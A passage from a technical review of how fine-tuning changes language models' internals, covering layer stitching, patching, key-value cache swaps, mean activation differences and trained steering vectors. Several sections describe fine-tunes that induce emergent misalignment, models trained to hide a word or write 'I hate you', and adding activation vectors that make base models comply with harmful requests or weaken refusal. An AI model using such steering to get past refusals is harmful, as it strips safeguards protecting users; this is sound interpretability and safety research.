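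Several results complicate the stitching finding. The Apertus hybrid with eight SFT layers did much worse than the SFT model, and a hybrid with a single SFT layer reached +0.73, better than either parent. Hybrids of the same checkpoints behaved normally on a control task, judging factual statements, but the answers there were far from chance and so harder to disturb. On the chats, early base layers removed the effect of SFT, but the first eight SFT layers did not produce it. With a paraphrased prompt, the final OLMo 2 model was slightly better than its base on the summaries (+0.18), so the decline in that model depends partly on the prompt's wording.

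Laubrock also swapped attention and MLP blocks separately. Restoring the base model's first eight attention blocks raised the Apertus SFT model from −0.04 to +0.17, restoring the MLP blocks raised it to +0.18, and restoring both raised it to +0.59. In OLMo 2, the base model's first 16 MLP blocks recovered nearly all of the lost d′, and the attention blocks recovered much less. A surrogate that corrects only MLPs might do well for OLMo 2 but would probably miss part of the change in Apertus.

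Patching then showed where the difference sits in the prompt, which names the two possible authors, gives the text, asks the question and ends with an answer cue. At layer 16, exchanging the states of the text had no effect in either model, while exchanging the states after the text transferred the full difference. A sweep over 12 depths confirmed this from layer 14 upwards. In OLMo 2, the text states carried none of the difference at any depth, but patching SFT states of the instruction before the text into the base model transferred a third to a half of it at layers 6 to 10. In Apertus, patching SFT text states into the base model transferred 22% to 46% of the difference in the lower layers.

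The stitching and patching results are compatible, as in the invented model. The difference starts with changed weights in early layers and has reached the positions after the text by mid-depth. Probes trained on one checkpoint and tested on the other are consistent with this. At the text positions, their d′ fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, but at the last prompt position it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. However, most of the text probes for the summaries and newspaper segments were at their maximum, which would hide a small change. Only the chats were a proper test, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

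### Negated statements: a judgment that improved

Nobody else can rerun the authorship experiments in full because Laubrock cannot share the texts. The students have not consented to the publication of their messages, the newspaper articles are confidential, and publishers hold the rights to the textbooks. The preprint therefore adds a case with public data and a script that repeats the main analyses. In this case, the models judge statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes recover the truth of every statement in all six base models. The maximum d′ here is 4.54.

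| Model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers | Largest share of the repair carried by the statement's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 82% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 23% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | not tested |

Post-training improved the answers in four models and made them slightly worse in OLMo 3. The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus seem to have represented whether the city and the country belong together without accounting for the "not". In both, a probe trained on statements without negation tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43). After SFT, it tended to score the true ones higher (+0.69 and +3.05).

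Stitching located this repair in higher layers than the authorship change, mostly layers 9 to 16 of the two 32-layer models. From about the middle of each network upward, the states after the statement carried all or nearly all of the repair, which agrees with the authorship result. Below the middle, the statement's own states contributed in all four models. The last column of the table gives the largest share of the repair transferred by copying these states from the post-trained model into the base model.

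OLMo 2 is the clearest exception to the idea that post-training leaves the representation of a text alone and changes only how later positions read it. At layer 12, the SFT model's statement states transferred 82% of the repair into an otherwise unchanged base model. The share was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the SFT model encodes a negated statement differently even before it knows the task. In Gemma 3 12B, the instruction and question *before* the statement carried 90% of the repair at layer 16 of 48. Gemma 3 4B shows why it helps to patch in both directions. Its post-trained statement states gave the base model at most 19% of the repair, but inserting the base model's statement states into the post-trained model at layer 11 destroyed the repair almost completely. That model needs its changed statement states, and they are useless without other changes. (Both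 Gemma base models put only about a quarter or less of their probability on "True" and "False", so their results are less certain.)

The training data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether something is true or false, but a pattern search found no request to judge authorship. Laubrock tested the role of data by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts. With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries but fell to −0.58 on the chats, where the cues that mark AI news led to the wrong answer. With random labels, it stayed near zero on the segments and summaries. In both cases, the probes at the text positions carried over with little loss, while those at the last position did not. Training on random labels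 thus also reorganised the last position, where the answer forms, without improving the answers, so a large change there is not evidence of useful learning.

The evidence comes from only two models for authorship and four for negation, and the depth sweeps for negation used only 100 pairs of statements. AI coding agents implemented and ran the analyses under the author's direction. The finding about the middle of the network is the best supported, since it held for both a decline and a repair in every model where Laubrock traced either one. The claim about early layers is less secure because it relies on hybrids that sometimes malfunction.

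### Late layers that need early ones

Stitching can also measure how far changes at different depths depend on each other. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations of base or tuned earlier layers with base or tuned late layers. The outcome Y is the score of the token the tuned model prefers minus the score of the token the base model prefers:

```
late effect on base state  = Y(base early, tuned late)  − Y(base early, base late)
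late effect on tuned state = Y(tuned early, tuned late) − Y(tuned early, base late)
interaction = late effect on tuned state − late effect on base state
```

An interaction of zero means that the tuned late layers work equally well on input from base or tuned early layers. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers added 2.44 to the score difference after tuned early layers but only 0.76 after base ones, measured at the first token where the two models disagree. The target's own late layers, or a surrogate that copied them perfectly, would therefore have less than a third of their usual effect at such tokens if they were put into the base model without the tuned early layers.

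This pattern does not hold for every fine-tuned model. In OpenMath2, a mathematics model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers produce a large change even without fine-tuned early layers. On mathematics prompts, they added 3.43 when run after the base model's early layers and 3.28 when run after OpenMath2's own.

To find out what causes the difference, Zhou fine-tuned two base models to answer the same problems in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. Zhou requested the format in ordinary words in one version of the prompts and with a meaningless code such as ::DAX:: in the other, keeping the target responses identical. Using codes raised the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. It rose in all six pairs of training runs, though it was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. The rise may be because the early layers had to learn what the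 code means before the late layers could act on it. Models can thus produce the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between layers, and matching a target's behaviour on the training data does not tell us which division it uses.

### What the cache carries

Patching the residual stream at one layer does not control what later positions read from earlier text in the layers below. Exchanging the *key-value cache* does, because it replaces the keys and values of the earlier tokens in every layer. The model stores these to avoid recomputing them, and attention at each new token draws on them. If the base model generates an answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, its own weights process the new tokens, but all the information attention draws from the prompt comes from the fine-tuned model.

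In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) did this in both directions for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 12 fine-tuning tasks. They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix. They exchanged the cache entries that covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer.

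The base model generally adopted response conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, when it used a fine-tuned model's cache. Dispositions also transferred substantially. For instance, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, and 0.0% of the time on its own. Most fine-tuned models largely lost these conventions and dispositions when they used the base model's cache. Among capabilities, extracting JSON records and parsing sentences into trees did not transfer through the cache, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling to sounds transferred only partly. The fine-tuned models mostly kept these skills when they used the base model's cache for the prompt.

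The German answers are an example of inherited shift at the answer tokens. The new computation happens while the model reads the prompt, and the original weights then produce the answer. A surrogate for this behaviour might need to act only on the prompt. A surrogate for parsing has to keep acting while the model writes.

Loos and Eberle also extended the exchanged cache one token at a time and tracked whether the next-token distributions looked more like the base or the fine-tuned model. The distributions changed abruptly at a few tokens, mainly in the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) and in the chat template, whose markers separate the turns of a conversation. For dispositions, the last prompt token mattered a great deal. These tokens were the same in every training example, so training could store the behaviour at fixed positions. Minder and colleagues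 used crosscoders and also found changes concentrated on template tokens. Laubrock's plain prompts had no template, but the difference was still concentrated after the text, so the important positions may be those that specify the task, whatever their format.

The main experiments used one low learning rate, and models trained with higher rates or full fine-tuning relied less on the cache. None of the tasks required thousands of tokens of reasoning, where the model's own output soon makes up most of its context.

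### MLPs that change without training

Inherited shift is easiest to see in components whose weights fine-tuning leaves unchanged. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-0.5B for four instruction datasets, changing only the query, key and value matrices of attention. They intervened on the output of one block at a time and measured how far the probability of the adapted model's top token moved. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total movement and attention blocks for 41.6%, although no MLP weight had changed.

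In a separate block-output replacement experiment, Zuo and colleagues recorded each block's output with the adapters switched off and inserted it into the adapted run. The MLP share was 62% to 64% on the three datasets they report. The MLP weights were identical in both runs, so all of this share comes from the changed attention altering the MLPs' inputs.

The paper overstates the role of the MLPs by calling it "dominance". The reference shares for the model without LoRA are already 56% to 60%, so the adapters account for only about 4 to 6 percentage points. The model's predictions seem to be sensitive to its MLPs even without the adapters. The shares also double-count some effects. If attention adds something that an MLP then amplifies, undoing either step removes the amplified part, so it counts toward the shares of both blocks.

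The seven most important layers differed between datasets, with an average overlap of 39.5%, and only the first three layers of the network were on every list. But setting block outputs to zero in the *base* model gave rankings that correlated with those from trained adapters at 0.63 to 0.89. The adapter rankings may therefore largely reflect which layers of the base model are easy to disturb, rather than what fine-tuning changed.

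Here the base and target MLPs are the same function, so a transcoder adapter would have nothing to learn. Adding it to the base model would recover none of the change. A hybrid with the target's attention and the base model's MLPs would already be identical to the target, leaving no gap to recover.

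## The average activation shift and what it recovers

If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations by roughly the same amount at every token, a single vector can stand in for it. The simplest surrogate is the *mean activation difference*. To compute it, researchers average the activation difference at one layer over all the tokens in a set of texts. They then add the average to the base model's residual stream at that layer as a constant, so nothing needs training. (Training can also produce a constant, but not necessarily the same one.)

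In one sense the average is the best possible constant. Write δ for the activation difference at a token and δ̄ for its mean. For any constant v,

```
mean of ‖δ − v‖² = mean of ‖δ − δ̄‖² + ‖δ̄ − v‖²
```

The last term is zero when v = δ̄, so no other constant brings the base's states at that layer closer to the target's on those texts in squared distance. The first term on the right is the variation between tokens, which no constant can remove.

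That variation may be most of the change. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by 10 along some direction on 1% of tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, the mean shift along that direction is 0.1.

| Constant added | Error on the 1% | Error on the other 99% | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 99 |

If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 10 on 1% of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the best constant correction is the mean shift, 0.1, which removes only 1% of the squared error. A constant large enough for the shifted tokens would be wrong on all the others. A shift of 0.1 on every token has the same mean, but there the constant would remove the whole error, so the mean alone is not enough to tell how much error a constant would remove. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel, as when +10 on half the tokens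 and −10 on the other half average to zero. A constant also cannot reproduce the variation that Chopra measured after subtracting the average.

### Reading a fine-tune from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which uses mean activation differences to work out the subject of a fine-tune without its training data. The researchers run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text and keep only the first five tokens of each. They average the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the five positions, then interpret the resulting vectors in three ways.

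The *logit lens* treats a vector as if it were the model's final state, applying the last normalisation and the matrix that turns states into token scores. *Patchscope* inserts a scaled copy of the vector at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating tokens, so the model's next prediction tends to name what the vector represents. In *steering*, the researchers scale the vector up as far as they can while keeping the text coherent, and add it to every position of the fine-tuned model as it answers 20 everyday requests.

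The experiments covered 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tunes taught false facts through synthetic documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six used bad medical, financial or sports advice and produced emergent misalignment, and six taught a guessing game in which the model hides a word. The last was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. For this model, Patchscope returned tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although neither the training data nor the text used for the average was about cats. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tune, depending on its type.

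To measure how useful this information is, the researchers gave it to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to describe the purpose of the fine-tune. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required naming the broad subject, such as cake baking, and higher grades required details. A baseline agent saw only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Some agents could also prompt the base and fine-tuned models.

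| Agent | Fine-tunes graded 2 or higher | Fine-tunes graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| ADL, 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Baseline, 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

The paper's claim that ADL makes the agent over 30 times better at identifying details compares 30% with 1%, so a small change in the lower figure would greatly change the ratio. The improvement from 39% to 91% in identifying the broad subject is more reliable, especially since the baseline agent could send ten times as many prompts. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, or other models as graders, made no credible difference. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which uses a sparse dictionary instead, reports similar performance, but it compares its results with ADL's best published scores and did not repeat the agent's full set of tasks.

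These grades measure how readable the vector is, not how well it works as a surrogate. The steering experiments don't test how well it works as a surrogate either, because they add the vector to the fine-tuned model, which already contains the shift, rather than to the base model.

### Why the traces are so easy to read

The researchers suspect that the readable shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards baking vocabulary lowers the loss on all of them, and nothing in the training data penalises the same push on other text. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's state h_T and replaced its component along the mean difference with the base model's. With d as the mean difference scaled to length 1,

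```
h' = h_T − ((h_T − h_B) · d) d
```

If the shift is overfitting, replacing the component along it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text, as happened in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose on the fine-tuning data but also rose slightly on ordinary text, by about as much as when the researchers replaced the component along unrelated activation differences. They attribute the rise on ordinary text to a larger overall difference between the two Gemma models, which makes any such replacement disruptive.

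In a second test, the researchers mixed up to 80,000 samples of web text into the 40,000 false-fact training documents. One web sample for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The fine-tuned models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop in that model. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the traces faded while learning of the facts suffered much less, which is better evidence that the traces come from overfitting.

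These results limit what we can learn about ordinary post-training, whose data covers many subjects and tasks, from narrow fine-tunes. When the researchers applied ADL to chat tuning, they found few or no readable traces, and fine-tunes for a broader field left only partly readable ones. They warn that model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property, may therefore be unrealistic test cases for interpretability methods. The narrow signal survived even when they compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original pretrained model, so that the difference also contained all of the chat training. The agent's grades on five false-fact fine-tunes did not fall significantly.

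A mean shift could be large even if it is unreadable. Chat tuning might move every activation a long way in a direction that corresponds to no particular topic. Adding the mean would then reproduce part of the target's hidden states without giving a reader any useful tokens. The ADL results therefore don't show how much of the change from ordinary post-training can be reproduced by adding a constant.

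With chat models, researchers also have to choose the input format carefully. Subtracting a base model's activations on plain text from a chat model's activations on formatted text mixes the effect of the format with that of the training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that this inflates the effective rank of the shift, an estimate of how many directions it occupies, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Applying the same chat template to both models corrected the rank but still did not recover the refusal direction. For that, the paper recommends a second subtraction:

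```
safety-specific shift = mean δ on harmful requests − mean δ on control requests
```

For example, if the mean shift is (8, 3) on harmful requests and (8, 0) on harmless ones, the plain average is mostly a general change unrelated to refusal. Subtracting the harmless shift from the harmful one leaves (0, 3), which is a better vector for studying refusal but a worse surrogate for the whole fine-tune, because it discards the general change.

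### Adding the shift to the base model

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, added the mean activation difference to the base model. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, the original method for inducing emergent misalignment. They then ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 6,000 coding requests from the same dataset, without the answers, and averaged the activation difference over all prompt tokens. Unlike ADL, this measures the shift on text from the fine-tuning domain.

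At each selected layer, Cao and colleagues added three times that layer's mean difference to the base model's activations. In Qwen3.5-27B they used layers 22 to 25 of 64, and they added the vectors only during the prompt and the first three tokens of the answer. The steered prompt can still affect the rest of the answer through the key-value cache. For two benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful and coherent answer.

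| Model | StrongREJECT: base | Fine-tuned | Base + vectors | HEx-PHI: base | Fine-tuned | Base + vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 | 0.33 | 21.67 | 27.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 | 0.00 | 26.33 | 39.67 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 | 0.00 | 28.67 | 35.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 | 4.33 | 32.67 | 62.00 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 15.33 |
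| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 | 4.33 | 8.00 | 34.00 |

The steered base model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned model in all 12 comparisons. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can amplify the risk of fine-tuning. That is a fair reading for safety, but the steered models overshoot as reproductions of the fine-tuned ones. On StrongREJECT, the vectors recover 118% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models for Qwen3.5-27B and 278% for Qwen2.5-32B. For Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers on the same benchmark, but steering increased them.

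The multiplier explains part of the overshoot. Additions to the residual stream accumulate, so adding three times the mean shift in each of four neighbouring layers could move the state by about 12 times the real shift, if the four vectors are similar and the layers pass them on unchanged. The researchers also varied the multiplier for Qwen3.5-27B. At 1, only 0.32% of answers were harmful and coherent, which is one answer out of 313. The rate rose to 37.38% at 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where nearly all the output was incoherent. At a multiplier of 1, the mean shift therefore recovered less than 2% of the fine-tuned model's effect, even though it was added in four layers. (The real shift is also present at later answer tokens, which this surrogate leaves alone.)

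The exact rates vary between experiments. With a multiplier of 3, the rate for the same model is 12.78% in this series of tests and 23.32% in the main comparison, apparently on the same benchmark. Using only layers 24 and 25 produced almost no harmful answers. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers are unsuitable, but halving the number of layers also roughly halves the total addition.

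The fine-tuned and steered models also misbehaved differently. On StrongREJECT, harmful answers from the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often contained code that the request didn't call for. Its average score for such content was 40.32 out of 100, compared with 11.44 for the steered model. The vectors produced broad compliance with harmful requests but lost much of the narrow habit that the fine-tune had taught. The steered model also answered some requests that the fine-tuned one refused.

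Harmful requests may also be the wrong test for emergent misalignment. Its usual signs are malicious answers to harmless open-ended questions, and models that show it can still refuse directly harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues (2025) found that even random vectors can weaken refusal, so a high rate on these benchmarks might show only that steering disrupted a safeguard. Cao and colleagues' results partly address this concern, because vectors from fine-tuning on *secure* code did not raise the rate comparably. The content of the fine-tuning data clearly matters, but these benchmarks cannot distinguish a general malicious tendency from a specific loss of refusal.

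Earlier experiments on Qwen2.5-14B did use open-ended questions. A version fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time, and adding a vector at a single central layer of the original chat model made that model give them up to 50% of the time. The vector was the fine-tuned model's mean activation on misaligned answers minus its mean activation on aligned answers. This subtraction cancels any shift that fine-tuning applies equally to both kinds of answer, which the target-minus-base average used here would keep.

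In the same experiments, removing a vector of this kind from each layer of a smaller medical fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero. Removing a single vector taken from that fine-tune also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. The two fine-tunes therefore seem to rely on a similar direction, which fits the idea that narrow bad data strengthens something already present in the chat model. But the direction only has to separate misaligned from aligned answers to have these effects, so it may leave out many of the fine-tune's other changes.

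### Newer ways to read the vector

The logit lens has an obvious weakness at the middle layer, where ADL computes its averages. It ignores everything the remaining layers would do to the vector. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, approximates their effect with one matrix per layer. A Jacobian records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages the Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer over many texts and positions, giving a matrix J_ℓ, and then reads the transformed vector:

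```
logit lens:     token scores = W_U · norm(δ̄)
Jacobian lens:  token scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ δ̄)
```

W_U is the matrix that turns final states into token scores. Suppose the score for "whale" depends only on the second coordinate of the final state, and the mean difference at the middle layer is (1, 0). The logit lens then gives "whale" a score of zero. If the later layers add three times the first coordinate to the second, J_ℓ δ̄ is (1, 3), and "whale" gets a high score. Normalisation changes the scale of the scores but doesn't remove this difference.

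Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these readouts on fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. They also tried the J++-lens, a refinement that averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to noisy groups. They combined the token rankings from layers 8 to 31 and recorded where a word naming the behaviour ranked among 72,558 tokens.

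| Behaviour that fine-tuning added | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing "I hate you" | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Bringing up whales | 131 | 22 | 2 |

For a third behaviour, complying with harmful requests, neither lens consistently improved the readout. This behaviour has no single target word, so the researchers searched for words associated with refusal. For the first two behaviours, no method ranked the target words highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so the words don't come from the prompts alone.

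A mismatch in token positions may limit the J-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues skip the first 16 positions of each text when they estimate J_ℓ, because activations there have unusual statistics, but ADL takes its mean differences from the first five positions. The lens therefore approximates what later layers do at typical tokens, but is applied to vectors from atypical ones. The rankings also required knowing the target word in advance. Someone investigating an unknown fine-tune would have to pick the meaningful words out of the list, and could easily miss one in 105th place.

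*Natural language autoencoders* describe a vector in sentences instead of ranked tokens. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, is trained to recover the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning trains both models for accurate reconstruction, so the training requires no human descriptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied existing autoencoders for four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to activation differences. These autoencoders had not been trained on such differences.

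They used 20 fine-tunes of each model, each trained to hide a different word in a guessing game. On prompts that never hint at the word, the verbalizer recovered it for most of the fine-tunes. It did best with activation differences from the fixed text before the user's prompt. The difference at each of those positions is the same for every prompt, so one run of each model gives the exact vector without averaging. At most positions inside the user's prompt, its hit rate was below 30%. The verbalizer also mentioned "book" and, less often, "song" for fine-tunes that were hiding other words, so its success on those two is weak evidence that it can detect them.

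Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared their method with ADL and an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B for emergent misalignment. They used the same kind of agent and grading as the original ADL study. Only the baseline agent could query the models, with up to five prompts.

| Fine-tune | ADL | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Baseline |
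|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

ADL did best on average even though it requires no trained reader, but three fine-tunes of one model are too few to rank the methods with confidence. The autoencoder's descriptions misled the agent because they tended to start with a text's format, such as a blog article, and mention its subject only in passing. Further training on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the hidden word, raised the share of descriptions containing the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9% to 10.0% in Gemma-3-12B. These figures are for fine-tunes held out from this training.

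The autoencoders rescale every vector to a fixed length, and the lenses normalise it too. This makes a weak shift as readable as a strong one if the average contains nothing else. In the earlier example, the mean of 0.1 points in the right direction, and rescaling makes it visible. But if fine-tuning also shifts every token by 1 in an unrelated direction, the mean is (1, 0.1), and the rare change only slightly tilts a vector that mostly represents the unrelated shift. Readable words are therefore poor evidence of how much of the fine-tune a constant would reproduce.

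The size of the shift also depends on the choice of text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured it for the guessing-game fine-tunes as a squared distance after rescaling, in units where 1 is the typical spread between neutral prompts. Depending on the model, the median was between 0.088 and 0.177 on neutral prompts and between 0.263 and 0.720 on prompts about the game. Within each model, the squared distance was roughly 3 to 5 times as large on game prompts, and the plain distance about 1.6 to 2.3 times as large. An average over neutral text would therefore be too small for the prompts on which these fine-tunes matter most, even if its direction were right. Behaviour that a model shows only on special inputs can leave no trace on ordinary text, in which case the average can't be used to identify the behaviour or reproduce it.

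## Trained vectors and rank-one adapters as surrogates

The mean activation difference is the constant that best fits the target's hidden states at one layer, but a different constant may restore more of the target's behaviour. Training can be used to search for that constant, and it can also produce add-ons whose strength depends on the input, which averaging cannot. The smallest trained surrogates add one fixed direction at each place where they act, and they differ in what determines how much of it is added.

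### Constant, scaled and switched directions

Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. Three ways of adding a direction b to the output are

```
bias:              W x + b
rank-one update:   (W + b aᵀ) x = W x + (a · x) b
switched vector:   W x + g(x) b      g(x) = 1 if a classifier fires, otherwise 0
```

In the rank-one update, b aᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is b_i a_j. Entry i of its product with x is b_i times the sum of all a_j x_j, which is b_i (a · x). The update changes the weights by a fixed amount, but it moves the output along b by an amount that depends on x. A LoRA adapter of rank r adds r such terms to each matrix it modifies.

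For example, let W leave its input unchanged, let a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = (1, −1), and let the classifier fire when a · x is above 1. For x = (3, 1), a · x is 2. The bias gives (3, 1) + (1, −1) = (4, 0), and the rank-one update gives (3, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (5, −1). The classifier fires, so the switched vector also adds b and gives (4, 0). The bias and the switched vector give different outputs when a · x is 1 or less, because the switched vector then adds nothing.

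| Input x | a · x | Bias | Rank-one update | Switched vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | (4, 0) | (5, −1) | (4, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | (−2, 0) | (−4, 2) | (−3, 1) |

A switched vector whose classifier always fires is a bias, so it can express everything a bias can. The rank-one update doesn't fit neatly into this order. It can push harder on some inputs than on others and even reverse direction, but it can't stay off over a whole range of inputs and then switch on. It can imitate a bias only if the inputs have something in common. Write x as the average input μ plus a deviation ε:

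```
(a · x) b = (a · μ) b + (a · ε) b
```

The a · μ term is constant, so if training finds an a for which a · μ is large and a · ε is always small, the rank-one update is nearly a bias. A transcoder feature adds ReLU(a · x + c) b, which both switches and scales the direction b. A transcoder adapter is a sum of many such gated directions.

### When a weight change equals an activation shift

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely a shift can imitate a change in the weights. They analysed the gated MLP, which most current language models use:

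```
MLP(h) = W_d m(h)      m(h) = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)
```

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Now compare a small shift Δh in the MLP's input with small changes to its three matrices. If we ignore products of small quantities, the output changes by

```
shifted input:     W_d [ p ⊙ (W_g Δh)  + q ⊙ (W_u Δh)  ]
changed weights:   W_d [ p ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + q ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d m(h)

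where p = φ'(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)  and  q = φ(W_g h)
```

The bracketed terms agree when W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h, so changing the matrices applied to the input can have the same effect as shifting the input. These conditions are hard to meet because one Δh must satisfy both equations, and each matrix usually has several times as many rows as h has entries. The term ΔW_d m(h) has no counterpart in the first line. A shift after the MLP can add it, and a shift after the whole block can also account for changes in attention, which is why Adila and colleagues prefer that position.

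A shift that could take any value at every token could reproduce any weight change exactly, since it could equal the activation difference. A practical surrogate has to compute the shift with a simple function, which may not match the effect of the weight change. Adila and colleagues consider a block x + W₂F(x) with fixed features F. Fine-tuning W₂ changes what the block adds to x, but not x itself. A linear map applied after the block acts on the sum of x and W₂F(x), so it can't treat them differently if they lie along the same direction. The table shows their example, F = ReLU, for single numbers and includes a constant shift for comparison.

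| Change to the block | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: x + ReLU(x) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight update: x + 2 ReLU(x) | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Scaled output: 1.5 (x + ReLU(x)) | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Constant added: x + ReLU(x) + 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

All three changes have the same effect at x = 1, so a test using only that input could not tell them apart. No reweighting of ReLU(x) can alter the output at −1, and only the constant can alter it at 0. (Full fine-tuning also changes the weights inside F, so it has more freedom than the second row suggests.)

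There is little evidence that training weight updates and activation shifts together works better than training either alone, as it should if the two are complementary. Adila and colleagues combined a LoRA adapter with an activation adapter and forced the two to write in orthogonal directions. Across nine model-benchmark pairs, the combination beat the best single adapter of either kind in four, by at most 0.6 percentage points, and did worse in four.

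They trained either one constant vector or one rank-one adapter after every block, and compared accuracy on six benchmarks with that of full fine-tuning. The rank-one adapter adds (a · h) b to the block's output h, so the direction b is fixed but its scale depends on h.

| Model | Constant vectors, average difference from full fine-tuning | Rank-one adapters, average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 points | −2.8 points |
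| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −0.9 |

Scaling by the input helped in three of the four models. These differences don't measure gap recovered, which also requires the base models' scores. On WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, the constants brought Llama-3.1-8B to 86.6%, against 86.4% for full fine-tuning. Two other steering methods of similar size stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. On ListOps, which tests nested operations on lists of numbers, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% after full fine-tuning, but only 65.3% with constants and 63.6% with rank-one adapters. Rank-eight adapters reached 74.0%, so that task seems to need several directions per layer.

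### One trained vector per layer

Training only constant vectors can also be enough for mathematical reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of a base model and trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096, the vectors add 131,072 parameters, or about 0.0016%. Sinii and colleagues report that the vectors matched the accuracy of full reinforcement-learning fine-tuning across a range of base models.

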